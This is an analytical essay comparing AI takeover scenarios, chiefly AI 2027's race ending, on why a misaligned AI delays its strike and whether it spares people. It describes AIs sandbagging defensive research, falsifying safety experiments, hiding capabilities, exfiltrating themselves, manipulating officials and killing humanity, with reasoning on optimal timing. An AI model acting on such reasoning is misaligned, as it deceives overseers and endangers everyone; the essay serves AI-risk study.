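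Lukas Finnveden replied that Buterin's first precondition was probably meant to address this, since it implies that no single AI controls all the armed forces, even in the United States. He doubted that local police AIs could resist a national military, but he thought the government might well buy AI from several companies and have different systems run different units. That wouldn't help if all the systems turned out to be misaligned and joined forces.

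Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could build up its forces so that they would survive the failure of all OpenBrain's AIs, but he gave three reasons why it wouldn't. It would lose time in the race against China. Its leaders decided in late 2027 that the AIs were safe, and everything since has seemed to confirm it. And the AIs, which are better at politics than any human, would steer the decision. The first reason no longer applies after the two countries end their arms race in 2029, but by then they have agreed to put the same AI on all their chips.

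### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo saw no contradiction between the medical advances in the infographic and the lack of defences. Plenty of amazing technology appears in 2028 and 2029, but nearly all of it comes from the AIs of OpenBrain and DeepCent or from systems derived from them. An aligned superintelligence competing with them might well produce Buterin's wearable device. Without such a competitor, he said, only the misaligned AIs could make the device, and they would sabotage it if it got in the way of their plans. Abram Demski argued more generally that the AIs could fail to develop a defensive technology that threatened to block the takeover, or could develop a poor version. They would have no such reason to hold back a cure for cancer, which doesn't threaten them and makes people grateful.

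The same reply applies to the personal advisers. Kokotajlo wrote that in the race ending, humanity never learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. DeepCent may have systems that could compete with OpenBrain's, but they are misaligned too, and American leaders wouldn't trust a Chinese adviser and shouldn't. An adviser might also have little to catch, because most of Agent-5's advice is excellent. A program that looked for scams and dark patterns would usually approve it. *AI 2027* deliberately avoids claiming that a superintelligence can talk anyone into anything, and in its view the story would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

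The argument about who builds the defences is weaker for simple equipment. Human engineers already understand air filters and ultraviolet lamps and could install them years before anyone built Agent-5. A city could test its filters with ordinary instruments, without relying on an AI. Software proofs and immune treatments designed by a superintelligence are much harder to check. Thane Ruthenis, who expected a superintelligence to tamper with any tool it gave people, thought it could even write a mathematical proof that exploited a bug in the program checking it.

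Simple equipment helps only if people want it, however, and a commenter called Viliam thought an AI could easily stop them wanting it. It could make preparing for disaster look ridiculous, distract everyone with culture wars, and keep a list of the few who prepared anyway. He guessed that fewer than 1% of people would be ready. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said he hadn't read Buterin's essay yet, was sceptical that defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He also noted that the Covid pandemic hadn't led to a shutdown of gain-of-function research, which makes germs more dangerous in order to study them, let alone to large, fast investment in defences. These examples show that societies are slow to prepare, which Buterin had already granted about the present, but not what societies would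 do with much better technology and cheap robot labour.

Demski also thought it was a mistake to go through the AI's weapons one by one, because a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any that people can think of. That may be true, but the same argument could be used to dismiss any proposed defence without examining it. *AI 2027* itself says that much of the project's value would have been lost if it had just claimed that a smart enough system would find some way to win.

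Kokotajlo therefore asked Buterin to write a scenario. It would have one page on defences that people could start building immediately, one on where events first depart from *AI 2027*, and one to three on how the misaligned AIs fail to take over by 2035 even though political and corporate leaders trust them. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck on the advisers, because nobody would have the skill to build them before 2028, and by then OpenBrain and Agent-5 might already be undermining anyone who tried. Consensus-1's long wait in 2029 and 2030 would come too late to help, because people would have to build their defences before Agent-5 wins over the government, which takes it only a few months from December 2027.

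### Would anyone notice the missing research?

An AI that holds back defensive technology for two years has to hide what it is doing, which Tom Davidson thought would be risky. If humans noticed that the AI had missed an insight it could easily have had, they would suspect it of deliberately underperforming. They could then train that behaviour away, perhaps along with the misalignment behind it.

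Kokotajlo thought OpenBrain and Consensus-1 could easily get away with funding plenty of impressive defensive projects while leaving out the ones that would stop a takeover. He compared their situation to OpenAI's. If OpenAI's leaders really cared about preventing a concentration of power, he argued, they would spend some of the company's resources on improving its own governance and lobbying to make the same improvements compulsory for everyone. They don't, and one could call that very suspicious, but few people do because there is no strong consensus that the company should obviously be doing it. OpenAI can therefore do nothing, or fund something vaguely related to democratic AI.

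Davidson suggested that OpenBrain's staff could ask an early model, Agent-1, for the 50 most promising defensive projects, and separately ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence of misalignment, and the staff could train the AI to stop holding back. He admitted that OpenBrain probably wouldn't go to so much trouble and that the benefit was unclear even if it did.

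Kokotajlo applied the same test to OpenAI. He thought that if outside experts listed the ten best ways for the company to limit its own power, it would quite possibly be doing none of them. He didn't see people making a fuss about this, and he didn't think a fuss would work.

Finnveden thought that pushing for defences could work, depending on who did it. A few non-profits would achieve little, but pressure from the American government and most of civil society would have a substantial effect. He compared OpenBrain to the government in this example because the company has a lot of power over its own AIs. Kokotajlo agreed in the case of a company whose entire staff distrusted Agent-5 and wanted defences. But he had been imagining that the leaders trust Agent-5 and worry about competitors, terrorists and China, while a few junior employees are suspicious. Some employees would conclude that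 the AI was evil, but they couldn't convince enough of their colleagues, because an evil AI would look much like a reasonable one with somewhat different priorities.

Suppose the AI quietly neglects 20 useful projects. If each had a 5% chance of producing evidence that the leaders would accept, the chance of at least one exposure would be 64%. At 0.5% each, it would be about 10%. Davidson is in effect arguing for something like the first case and Kokotajlo for the second. AI 2027 supports Kokotajlo, since OpenBrain's leaders had much better evidence in October 2027 and still voted to continue.

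Davidson's test also can't detect bad work, only missing ideas. A scheming AI could list all 50 of the experts' projects and then do the important ones poorly. The test would be more useful if OpenBrain ran it early, because Agent-1 comes before the models that scheme, and even Agent-2 is mostly aligned. A list from 2026 would give people something to compare with Agent-5's work in 2028.

The AIs may have more trouble hiding their own methods of evaluating alignment, and Eli Lifland thought this difficulty might be "a significant constraint" on them. The AIs use these methods themselves, so they can't neglect the research as they could neglect a defensive project.

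The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* shows how people might uncover such a secret. OpenBrain locks Agent-4's shared memory, so the copies can no longer coordinate easily, and brings in several dozen outside experts. The experts take frozen versions of the model from previous weeks, isolate them and ask each one the same questions about its research. The copies all claim that the work is too complicated for humans, but when the experts ask for details, they tell lies that contradict each other. The experts work out that Agent-4 has mostly solved how to read a model's thoughts and was hiding its results, which is enough evidence for OpenBrain to shut it down.

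People in the race ending could try the same thing in 2028, but they would need permission. The authorities would have to agree to cut off Agent-5, whose advice they almost always take, and Agent-5 would have had months to prepare a consistent story.

### What people learn from the quiet years

The trust that people build up by 2029 threatens Buterin's third precondition even without censorship, because people who feel safe don't spend money on defences.

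How much a quiet year should reassure people depends on how likely a hostile AI is to slip up. Suppose someone begins the year thinking there is a 50% chance that the AI is hostile. If a hostile AI had a 1% chance of giving itself away each week, a quiet year should lower that person's estimate to 37%. If the weekly chance were 0.1%, the estimate should fall only to 49%. Agent-5 is careful enough that 0.1% is probably closer to the truth, and people in the story come to trust it far more than their evidence justifies.

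In a note, *AI 2027* sketches a typical argument from 2028. The sceptic points out that superintelligent AIs wrote the arguments for their own safety, that these arguments aren't proofs, and that some of the assumptions look subtly wrong. The other person replies that of course they aren't proofs, the assumptions seem fine, and nothing bad has happened so far. The sceptic is right on every point but has nothing new to add, while the other side can point to a longer stretch without trouble every week. Officials who refuse to use Agent-5 at all also lose out to rivals who do, so fewer and fewer independent people hold power.

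Kokotajlo described the same difficulty in real AI development on an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The host asked why developers couldn't keep fixing problems as they appeared, as OpenAI presumably would after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Kokotajlo answered that some failures, such as a smart AI hiding its misalignment, become obvious only when it is too late, so developers can't just test for them.

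*Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, a reader's alternative version of the race, sides with Buterin and predicts at least one event that would alert the United States and the rest of the world to the danger. Governments would then regulate superintelligent AI heavily and almost ban it. AI Futures Project included such an event in its 2026 scenario about competing AIs. A model that a hospital network uses to update its software removes a rarely used safety check, and four patients die of overdoses. The model's developer finds that the model knew about the danger and raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4% to 9%. Congress orders security tests of the most advanced models.

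But that model was only following habits that had earned it high scores in training, not plotting. Warnings like this one come from careless AIs, and a patient, hostile AI tries to avoid giving them, so people are most likely to be warned before the wait begins. In *AI 2027*, the memo leaked in October 2027 is that warning, but it isn't enough.

### Whose side is time on?

In the race ending, waiting helps the AI because everyone who could use the time to prepare a defence works for it or trusts it. Each month it gains robots and influence, and people become less suspicious. In Buterin's scenario, some of the same new technology belongs to people and AIs that Consensus-1 doesn't control, so each month also makes an attack harder.

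Buterin and Kokotajlo mostly agree about what determines whether defence could work. Buterin wrote that defence is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead" and nobody else keeps up. *AI 2027* describes such a world. Kokotajlo agreed that longer timelines would leave more room for defensive technology, and that building one dominant AI and hoping it is aligned shouldn't be the only plan.

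He disagreed with Buterin's preference for protecting possible victims over hunting down attackers. He said societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because they can't give everyone body armour. He thought the world could perhaps tolerate some misaligned AIs if they were weak, but the most powerful ones had to be trustworthy at all times. Buterin's proposals also partly depend on trustworthy powerful AIs, since they need the second-strongest AI to be on the humans' side.

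So the answer depends on whether we assume there is a trustworthy AI close enough to the leader to matter. Having more companies doesn't guarantee one, because their AIs could all be misaligned. But Gatlen expects the companies to take different approaches to alignment, which would at least improve the odds that one of them succeeds.

AI Futures Project explored this case in its 2026 scenario. One American company has an aligned AI, Elara-3, and in November 2027 the government gives it most of OpenBrain's computing power. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally have infiltrated the armed forces of several countries, but they estimate only a 10% chance of taking over. They could gather more resources if they waited, but Elara-3 would improve faster and they would soon lose their advantage. So they immediately try to start a war between humans, and when the United States responds with restraint, they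 negotiate. They agree to leave Earth alone in return for three-quarters of the rest of the universe.

The result follows partly from the team's assumptions, which include slightly easier alignment and a more competent American government. It still shows that Agent-4 waits in *AI 2027* because of its circumstances, since an AI with much the same goals acts within weeks when an aligned rival is catching up.

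Buterin's defences could have a similar effect. If people began installing defences that would cut an AI's chance of success from 90% to 70% within a year, the earlier model of waiting implies that the AI should strike before they finished. It might not be able to if it still depended on human workers or if people could still switch it off. Otherwise, a visible defence programme started in 2029 could bring the attack forward. Finishing the defences before any AI could win would avoid this risk.

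Kokotajlo's more recent proposals also put preparation first. In *AI 2040*, a July 2026 plan that AI Futures Project recommends but doesn't predict, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo said that companies should publish how they train their models, AI should spread widely, and other companies and countries should be able to catch up with the leaders. Much of this would satisfy Buterin, who wants wide access to AI and favours slowing down. These measures would also make secret sabotage harder, because outsiders could look for it.

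The team gives this plan, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if governments adopt it, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. If they don't, he doubts that anyone will solve alignment in time. Without alignment, there would be no trustworthy AI to build the defences.

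## Why does the wait end in 2030, and could it have lasted longer?

The wait ends in mid-2030 because Consensus-1 no longer needs people and they are in the way of its factories. It could have lasted much longer. The AI stops depending on human labour during 2029, months before it strikes, and it would lose almost nothing by leaving people alone and building elsewhere.

### What people are worth to the AI

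Agent-5 begins 2028 without enough factories or robots, so it needs people to build them. Wall Street invests trillions in the special economic zones, and workers who have lost their jobs to AI move there for huge salaries and shares in the business. According to a note in *AI 2027*, trade with the human economy helps most at this stage, because the young robot economy depends on outside deliveries and can strip a lot of existing equipment for parts. The plan is to convert ordinary factories to make robots, use the robots to build better factories, and repeat this until the robot economy is as large as the human one. After that, the robot economy has to find its own raw materials and energy.

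An AI that killed everyone in 2028 would lose its builders and most of its suppliers. By late 2029 it would lose very little, because the robot economy can make more of what it needs, and its needs have outgrown what people could supply. Only a few niche industries still trade with the robot economy. AI 2027 gives the example of people who find old, unused equipment and sell it for scrap. By early 2030, people mainly affect the AI by occupying land it wants.

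The zones still rely on human trade at the end of 2028 but hardly do by late 2029. Dependence on people therefore explains between 12 and 24 months of the 30-month wait, but little of the last six to nine months.

The story's own numbers make it doubtful that people would be obsolete so soon. At the end of 2028, the zones make a million robots a month. AI 2027 describes economic growth speeding up roughly thirtyfold over a few years. The human economy doubles about every 20 years, so it would then double every seven or eight months. By a rough calculation, the world would have about 60 million robots by mid-2030, compared with more than three billion working people. To replace them all, each robot would have to do the work of more than 50 people. That may be possible, since robots can work day and night and other machines would do much of the work. Growth could also be much faster by then.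 If it isn't faster, Consensus-1 kills most of the world's workers while it could still use them.

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, researcher Max Harms agrees with most of the race ending but thinks it relies too much on humanoid robots, since billions of human workers already exist and follow instructions quite well. But he also expects crude nanotechnology to arrive sooner than it does in the scenario, which could end the AI's dependence on people earlier.

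Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* rejects the assumption that human labour is obsolete by late 2029. Most industrial revolutions raised productivity by an extra 0.5% to 1% a year for decades. The reviewer expects AI to do better, but also expects bottlenecks to slow its adoption. If the reviewer is right, the AI would need human labour, and so have to keep people alive, for longer. That dependence would explain more of the wait than it does in the story.

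### What killing people adds

By 2030 Consensus-1 easily gets permission to build in human areas, so it isn't obvious what it gains by killing the people who give it permission.

Captured governments can let the AI build on prairies and icecaps, but people still need homes, food and clean air, and the robot economy is growing too fast to avoid pollution. *AI 2027* says that expansion into human areas would have caused resistance earlier. If the expansion continued, people might eventually have to move into sealed shelters, which even a very trusted AI could find hard to explain.

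An AI might kill people because they threaten it. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gives this reason in *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" Like Yudkowsky, he also mentions that people could create other AIs. The AI might instead want the land and energy that people use. Or it might keep building until the planet could no longer support human life, without setting out to kill anyone.

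In the race ending of AI 2027, the AI, Consensus-1, wants resources and finds people "too much of an impediment". But it treats them like a dangerous enemy, secretly infecting almost everyone with biological weapons before triggering the weapons with a chemical spray.

Resources are a weak motive for killing people if the AI cares so much about reliability. By Ord's figures, a month's delay loses about one part in 60 billion of the reachable universe. If sparing people would slow its expansion by a month, and the AI cares only about how much of the universe it ends up with, killing them makes sense only if the attack adds less than a one-in-60-billion chance of losing everything. It's hard to see how any attack on eight billion people could be that safe.

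Removing a threat could justify a much larger risk. If living people had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of ruining the AI's plans, leaving them alive for about five weeks would be as risky as an attack with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of failure. If their yearly chance were one in a million, the risk would take a century to reach that level.

In late 2029, most people trust Consensus-1 and few would resist it, so the danger they pose to it may be closer to the lower figure. That danger would probably rise in 2030 as the factories made people's lives worse. The trigger makes most sense if Consensus-1 strikes before people have a strong reason to turn against it, although AI 2027 doesn't give this explanation.

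### Critics of the killing and its timing

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, wrote in the comments on his *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that killing people at the end of *AI 2027* makes almost no difference to the AI's chances of taking over. He thought killing large numbers earlier wouldn't have helped either, because it would have made events less predictable and might have provoked a stronger response. The AI could gain power more safely by waiting.

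A commenter thought that most rogue AIs would do better to kill people early. An AI that still had something to fear from humanity would risk missile launches, sabotage or a competing AI while it waited. It should therefore release a killer virus as soon as there were enough robots to manage without people, which would make the rest of its plan much simpler. By this reasoning, Consensus-1 should have attacked around late 2029, unless it was already so powerful that it didn't need to attack at all.

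They also disagreed about how well human coups predict what an AI would do. Greenblatt noted that coups are surprisingly bloodless, and that avoiding bloodshed is often the plotters' best strategy. Others replied that coup leaders need people to govern, or need foreign countries to keep buying their exports. An AI with its own robots would need neither. That difference matters in 2030, but for most of 2028 Agent-5 is more like an ordinary coup leader because it still needs human workers.

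Harms doubts there would be a strike like the one in the story. He doesn't think a merged superintelligence would need a biological weapon or any other deliberate plan to kill everyone. He expects it to replace people with more efficient tools and put the rest through "hyperdomestication", changing them even more than breeders changed wolves into corgis. He thinks it might also tell people to kill themselves, or use ordinary robots to kill them when necessary.

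The corgi comparison comes from *AI 2027*. After the takeover in that scenario, bioengineered human-like creatures sit in offices and excitedly approve of everything, which satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. Harms thinks this probably doesn't go far enough. His version is no better for humanity, but the wait might not end on any single day.

### Would a victorious AI spare people?

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. He guesses that about half of the people alive would die on average, and that there is about a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

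| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% | 15% |
| The takeover itself, if industrial growth doesn't cause extinction | No figure, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |
| The AI wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 8% | 4% |

His estimate for industrial growth depends on how much the AI would lose by sparing people. Sheltering them would probably delay its expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even an extremely weak wish to keep people alive could be enough for it to spare them.

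Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that a misaligned AI would have some wish to keep people alive. It might care about people slightly, or expect a reward from others who care, such as aliens it meets later. It might also engage in *acausal trade*, in which parties that can't communicate cooperate by predicting what the others would do. He gives a 20% chance that a weak wish wouldn't be enough, which leaves about a 70% chance that people survive industrial growth for this reason. The AI might also care much more, or not want to grow quickly, so his final estimate is about a 25% chance that growth kills a large share of people.

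He gives three reasons why a weak wish might not be enough:

- the AI is so impatient that a month's delay matters to it;
- several AIs are in an industrial race and can't agree to slow down;
- the AI makes a mistake or never gets round to such a small priority.

The first two don't apply to Consensus-1, which is patient and has no rival, and the third seems unlikely for such a careful planner. The killing is plausible if Consensus-1's goals include no concern for people at all, but even slight concern would probably lead it to spare them. AI 2027 says that Agent-4, whose interests Consensus-1 partly serves, has almost no concern for what humans want, much as most people have almost none for what insects want.

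Several commenters thought Greenblatt expected too much from an AI's slight concern for humans. One pointed out that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents would spend their whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. Even a billionth of the AI's resources could be a whole galaxy, and the AI might always prefer to use it for something else. Another commenter estimated that the matter needed to keep one person in minimal comfort could instead make a computer that does as much work in one second as all of today's computers could do in about three billion years.

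Greenblatt replied that he meant a kind of caring that makes an agent willing to give up a small share of what it has, however rich it becomes. He argued that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He accepted that an AI caring only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to spare anyone. But he thought a limited respect for what other intelligent beings want could arise in AIs without serious efforts to produce it, since it did in humans. His critics answered that humans are a single example and that AIs develop under very different conditions.

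One reader of the notes on Redwood Research's website put the chance that an AI would care about people even a little at no more than 10–15%, mostly because of possible trade with aliens. The reader gave only about 1% to the AI learning to care in training, reasoning that alignment work good enough to produce real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover.

Greenblatt later became a bit less optimistic. He put the chance that an AI would care enough on its own to spare people at about 35%. He put the chance that trade would give it a reason to spare them at about 75%, provided that it cared about such trade and nobody offered more for another outcome. He raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%, but kept his estimate for extinction or near-extinction at about 25%. A commenter on *But why would the AI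 kill us?* thought the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths was closer to 50% than 99%.

An AI could spare people using only a small share of its resources, which is a good reason to doubt that a takeover must end in extinction. It is weaker evidence that people would survive, because no one knows whether training would leave an AI with even the slight concern for people it would need to spare them.

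### The stored brains

Robots scan the brains of the people Consensus-1 kills and store the copies for future study or revival. AI 2027 jokes in a note that "arguably" only a few people died. Greenblatt wouldn't count these people as survivors. He counts copying someone's mind without their consent as death unless they would accept it on reflection, and he agreed with a commenter that a copy nobody ever runs is effectively dead.

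The scans don't show that Consensus-1 cares about people. Its parents' goals centre on research, so it could want the brains as specimens. It could also want them for trade. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes argued that stored minds leave an AI with the most options, because it could revive them for a buyer who wanted living people or sell them to one who only wanted to study them.

Greenblatt thought that scanning people while they were alive would set an AI back about as much as keeping them alive, mainly because either would mean waiting while robots rounded them up. Consensus-1 avoids most of this delay by killing people before scanning them. It could therefore store their scans even if it didn't care at all whether they lived.

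### Could the AI have waited for decades?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that a hostile AI might hold back far longer than Consensus-1 does. Such an AI could be effectively immortal, so a few decades might mean little to it. It would work its way into power grids, banks, hospitals and supply chains while people came to rely on it for convenience and prosperity. By the time it acted openly, people would have lost most of their ability to resist.

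Much of this also happens in *AI 2027*, but it takes only about two years. The scenario predicts that within a few months of December 2027, senior officials will find losing access to Agent-5 as disabling as working without a laptop and being abandoned by their best friend. Another 20 years might make humanity more dependent, but the AI would gain little from that.

Being immortal also doesn't protect an AI from rivals, discovery or replacement. In the simple model of waiting described earlier, an AI with a 99% chance of winning if it strikes now gains by waiting 30 years for certainty only if the hazard stays below about one in 3,000 a year. An AI that started with a 50% chance and slowly reached 99% over the same period could accept a hazard of about 2.3% a year. Yampolskiy's argument is therefore more convincing for an AI that starts out weak in a world that changes slowly. Even then,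 the AI would have to survive many generations of newer models or make sure that they shared its goals.

The robot economy's growth also makes a long wait harder. If the economy covered a tenth of the Earth's surface in early 2030 and doubled in area every seven or eight months, it would cover the whole planet in about two years. Consensus-1 couldn't keep expanding it at that rate on Earth for decades and leave people where they were. It would have to slow the expansion, house people in shelters or expand into space instead.

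The AI would lose little by any of these. If it delayed its expansion into space by ten years, it would lose about one part in 500 million of the reachable universe. It also doesn't need the Earth for raw materials. AI 2027 says in a note that if the planet were special to Agent-4, the AI could preserve it and mine Mercury and the asteroids instead. Greenblatt estimates that sparing the Earth and growing more in space would delay an AI by less than three years, and probably by less than one.

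Moving into space first might even make the AI safer, because people on Earth would find it much harder to destroy an AI with self-sufficient bases elsewhere in the solar system. In the story, robots spread through space only after the killing. An AI that cared so much about reliability might have waited until such bases were running, and by then it would have had less reason to kill anyone.

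## How long do other takeover stories make the AI wait?

Few AIs in other takeover stories wait as long as Consensus-1 does after they become able to win. The closest match is the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where the AIs wait one to two years before openly overthrowing a government. In most other stories, the AI acts as soon as it can win, or earlier because it fears a rival.

### The delayed coup in the slowdown ending

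In the slowdown ending, the Oversight Committee votes the other way. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and starts again with AIs whose reasoning its researchers can read. By April 2028 this work has led to Safer-4, a superintelligence that serves the committee.

China keeps racing and ends up with a misaligned DeepCent-2. In June 2028 American diplomats warn the Chinese about it and offer them tests to run in their own datacenters. Older Chinese models run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests, since it is effectively in charge of security at those datacenters, but the talks make no progress.

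In July DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4. It deniably admits that it doesn't care about China, perhaps through hints in its public writing that only Safer-4 would understand. The two AIs make their bargain over space and the Chinese government, and hide it behind a public treaty that seems to give both countries nearly everything they want. A new AI, again called Consensus-1, enforces both agreements. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty.

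The two countries start replacing their chips in August. The new chips are a significant minority of the total by October, and the replacement takes several months, so most chips are probably new by early 2029. The AIs do nothing openly hostile until "sometime around 2030", when pro-democracy protests break out in China and the government's own AI systems sabotage its efforts to suppress them. The protests grow into a bloodless coup, with help from drones, and elections follow, all of it part of a plan: the superintelligences on both sides "had been planning this for years".

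If the coup happens during 2030, it comes 18 to 29 months after the secret deal. It comes about one to two years after early 2029, when most of the new chips would be in place. This second wait is at least as long as Consensus-1's in the race ending.

*AI 2027* gives no reason for this delay. The chip replacement probably explains the first few months, because the Chinese government might still be able to fight back until the new AI runs on most of its machines. The AIs may spend the rest of the delay waiting for mass protests, because they can then bring down the government without bloodshed and hand over to elected leaders. The Americans lose little in the meantime, since the treaty has already removed the threat of war.

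Safer-4 works for humans, so the long wait in this ending doesn't come from a wish to kill them. Kokotajlo and his colleagues seem to expect a superintelligence to take power patiently, whoever it serves. People living through the quiet years couldn't tell the two endings apart. *AI 2027* uses the same words for both economies, saying that copies of the AI in government (Agent-5 in one ending, Safer-4 in the other) manage the change "so adroitly that people are happy to be replaced".

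The dates in this ending also make the race ending's slow merger harder to explain. Here the AIs go from a summit in June to a deal in July and the first new chips in August. In the race ending, they reach an understanding during 2028 but don't merge until 2029. One possible reason is that the AIs are more evenly matched in the slowdown ending. In February 2028, the American AI speeds up research 200-fold and the Chinese one 150-fold, so neither can expect an easy victory. Agent-5 has a bigger lead in the race ending and might be less willing to share. But AI 2027 evidently doesn't assume that such a treaty has to take a year to arrange.

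### Sable attacks before it is sure of winning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story of an AI called Sable in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Sable takes about three years to destroy humanity, but it has a decisive advantage for very little of that time.

According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a company called Galvanic runs the AI Sable overnight on 200,000 chips to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable works out that it could get more of what it wants by escaping. It knows that Galvanic will train it further on the thoughts behind its successful answers, so it repeats the thoughts it wants future copies to have. It also hides its ability. In a passage from the book quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable could prove the Riemann Hypothesis,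 a famous unsolved problem, but holds back to avoid attention.

Days later, Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers. The copies coordinate, steal the file containing the model and set up an unmonitored copy on 2,000 chips. Sable also replaces Sable-mini, Galvanic's smaller public model, with a version it designed. For two months the public copies quietly gather money, human helpers and access to biology laboratories. After another three months, Sable worries mainly about other AIs. It ruins rival companies' training runs, stirs up scandals and introduces subtle flaws into chips, but it can't reach some military laboratories whose networks have no outside connection.

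Sable's solution is a virus that feels like a mild cold and causes 12 types of cancer about a month later. Existing drugs treat only eight of them, and those drugs are in short supply. Sable-mini can propose a cure for an individual patient after an hour's analysis, so humanity devotes every available AI chip to running it, and Sable can choose whom to save. Within six months, 10% of the world's population is dead, including a disproportionate number of AI researchers, because many attended a conference in San Francisco as the virus was first spreading. Resistance to automation disappears, and humanoid robots later take over the work of people who die.

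AI Impacts pointed out that an AI that kills everyone too soon may be left without electricity or spare parts. Sable avoids this problem by keeping the workers it needs and replacing them gradually. The plague also weakens Sable's rivals by killing their researchers and tying up the chips they would need.

People start dying of the plague within about six months of Sable-mini's release. The plague is irreversible, but it doesn't count as a strike in the sense used here because it isn't open. The authorities arrest a human researcher, and patients turn to Sable-mini for treatment. Sable probably doesn't have a decisive advantage when the deaths begin, because it still needs human workers and can't reach every rival.

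It gains one after three years, when it understands its own workings well enough to make itself smarter without changing its goals. It quickly becomes a superintelligence, and about a week of experiments gives it microscopic factories that can copy themselves. It then goes ahead without delay, so by this count Sable probably waits only a few weeks. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would probably kill people deliberately, but people might also die as a side effect when it boils the oceans to cool its reactors.

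In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 makes the same breakthrough in November 2027, only two months after it first appears. It can then build a stronger successor that shares its aims, and waiting works in its favor. Sable can't build such a successor for three years, and in any month of that time another laboratory could build an AI that surpasses it. This difference explains much of why Sable attacks early and Agent-5 doesn't.

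Sable hurries at the end partly because the expansion of the universe is moving distant galaxies out of reach, while Agent-5 accepts the same loss because it is tiny. Both choices make sense. By then Sable has almost nothing left to gain by waiting, so even a tiny loss is a good enough reason to hurry.

### Waits of months, days or no time at all

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025), by AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, is a story about U3, a misaligned AI at a company called OpenEye. It describes what Clymer calls his worst nightmare, not a prediction. OpenEye's closest American competitors are four months behind it, and another competitor, Deepsqueek, is seven months behind.

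U3 is patient at first. Its top priority is to become more intelligent, and OpenEye is happy to help, so U3 can make progress by doing its job well. Its work speeds up from 10 times the pace of a top human researcher to 100 times. In March 2026 it no longer fears discovery and makes "the turn". It plants malware throughout OpenEye's computers and falsifies the results of safety experiments, so that useless methods of reading its thoughts look promising and good ones look worthless.

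The turn is secret, so it isn't a strike either. U3 has prepared for OpenEye finding the malware. It estimates that a clean-up would take nearly six months of human work, and that OpenEye is unlikely to accept that delay with its competitors so close. It also plants false evidence so that it can claim an outside hacker corrupted it.

U3 then gives a compressed copy of itself to an informant for Israeli intelligence. Within months U3 is running in Israeli, Chinese and Russian datacenters, so some governments that might have backed a rival AI are running U3 instead. Another copy escapes onto the internet, earns money and collects computing power equivalent to 10,000 advanced AI chips. Pressure from competitors keeps OpenEye in a hurry, which protects U3 much as the fear of China protects Agent-4.

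By this stage, Clymer writes, "while the war has hardly begun, humanity has already lost". His story begins in February 2025 and takes about two years, which leaves roughly 11 months after the turn. U3's wait can't be longer than that, and it may be much shorter, because U3 is still gathering hardware for some of those months.

Gwern's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) moves much faster. Its opening section is headed "1 Second", and a later one "1 Day". The story depicts a *hard takeoff*, in which an AI goes from ordinary to overwhelming ability before people have time to react. An AI that improves this quickly has little need to spend a year lobbying. Gwern used only known kinds of neural networks and known effects of making them larger, to help readers imagine how existing methods might lead to such a jump.

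Bostrom's *Superintelligence* outlines a takeover in phases but gives no dates. People build an early AI, which improves itself until it is superintelligent. The AI then prepares in secret until it is strong enough not to need secrecy, and only then acts in the open. It might start with a strike, using weapons it has already secretly spread around the world.

Any delay in Bostrom's outline comes during the secret preparation, which can last as long as the AI needs. *AI 2027* describes Consensus-1 in late 2029 as able to act safely in the open but choosing not to, and Bostrom's outline has no such phase.

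In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario about competing AIs, Agent-4 doesn't wait either, because it never gains a decisive advantage and its aligned rival pushes it to act early.

### Accounts without a strike

In some accounts of how humanity might lose control, no AI chooses a date to attack. Paul Christiano describes two such failures in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). In one, people train AI systems to pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, because they can't measure what they really want. The systems get better at this, and human reasoning gradually loses its ability to compete with them. People still hold office and run companies, but they have less and less effect on what happens.

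The other failure is more sudden. Training produces some AI systems that seek influence because doing so helped them score well. They behave usefully as long as that benefits them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack puts society under strain, some systems go wrong, and their failures set off others until people can't regain control. The crisis determines the timing, and no AI has spent years delaying an attack it was sure to win, although the result may look like a coordinated uprising.

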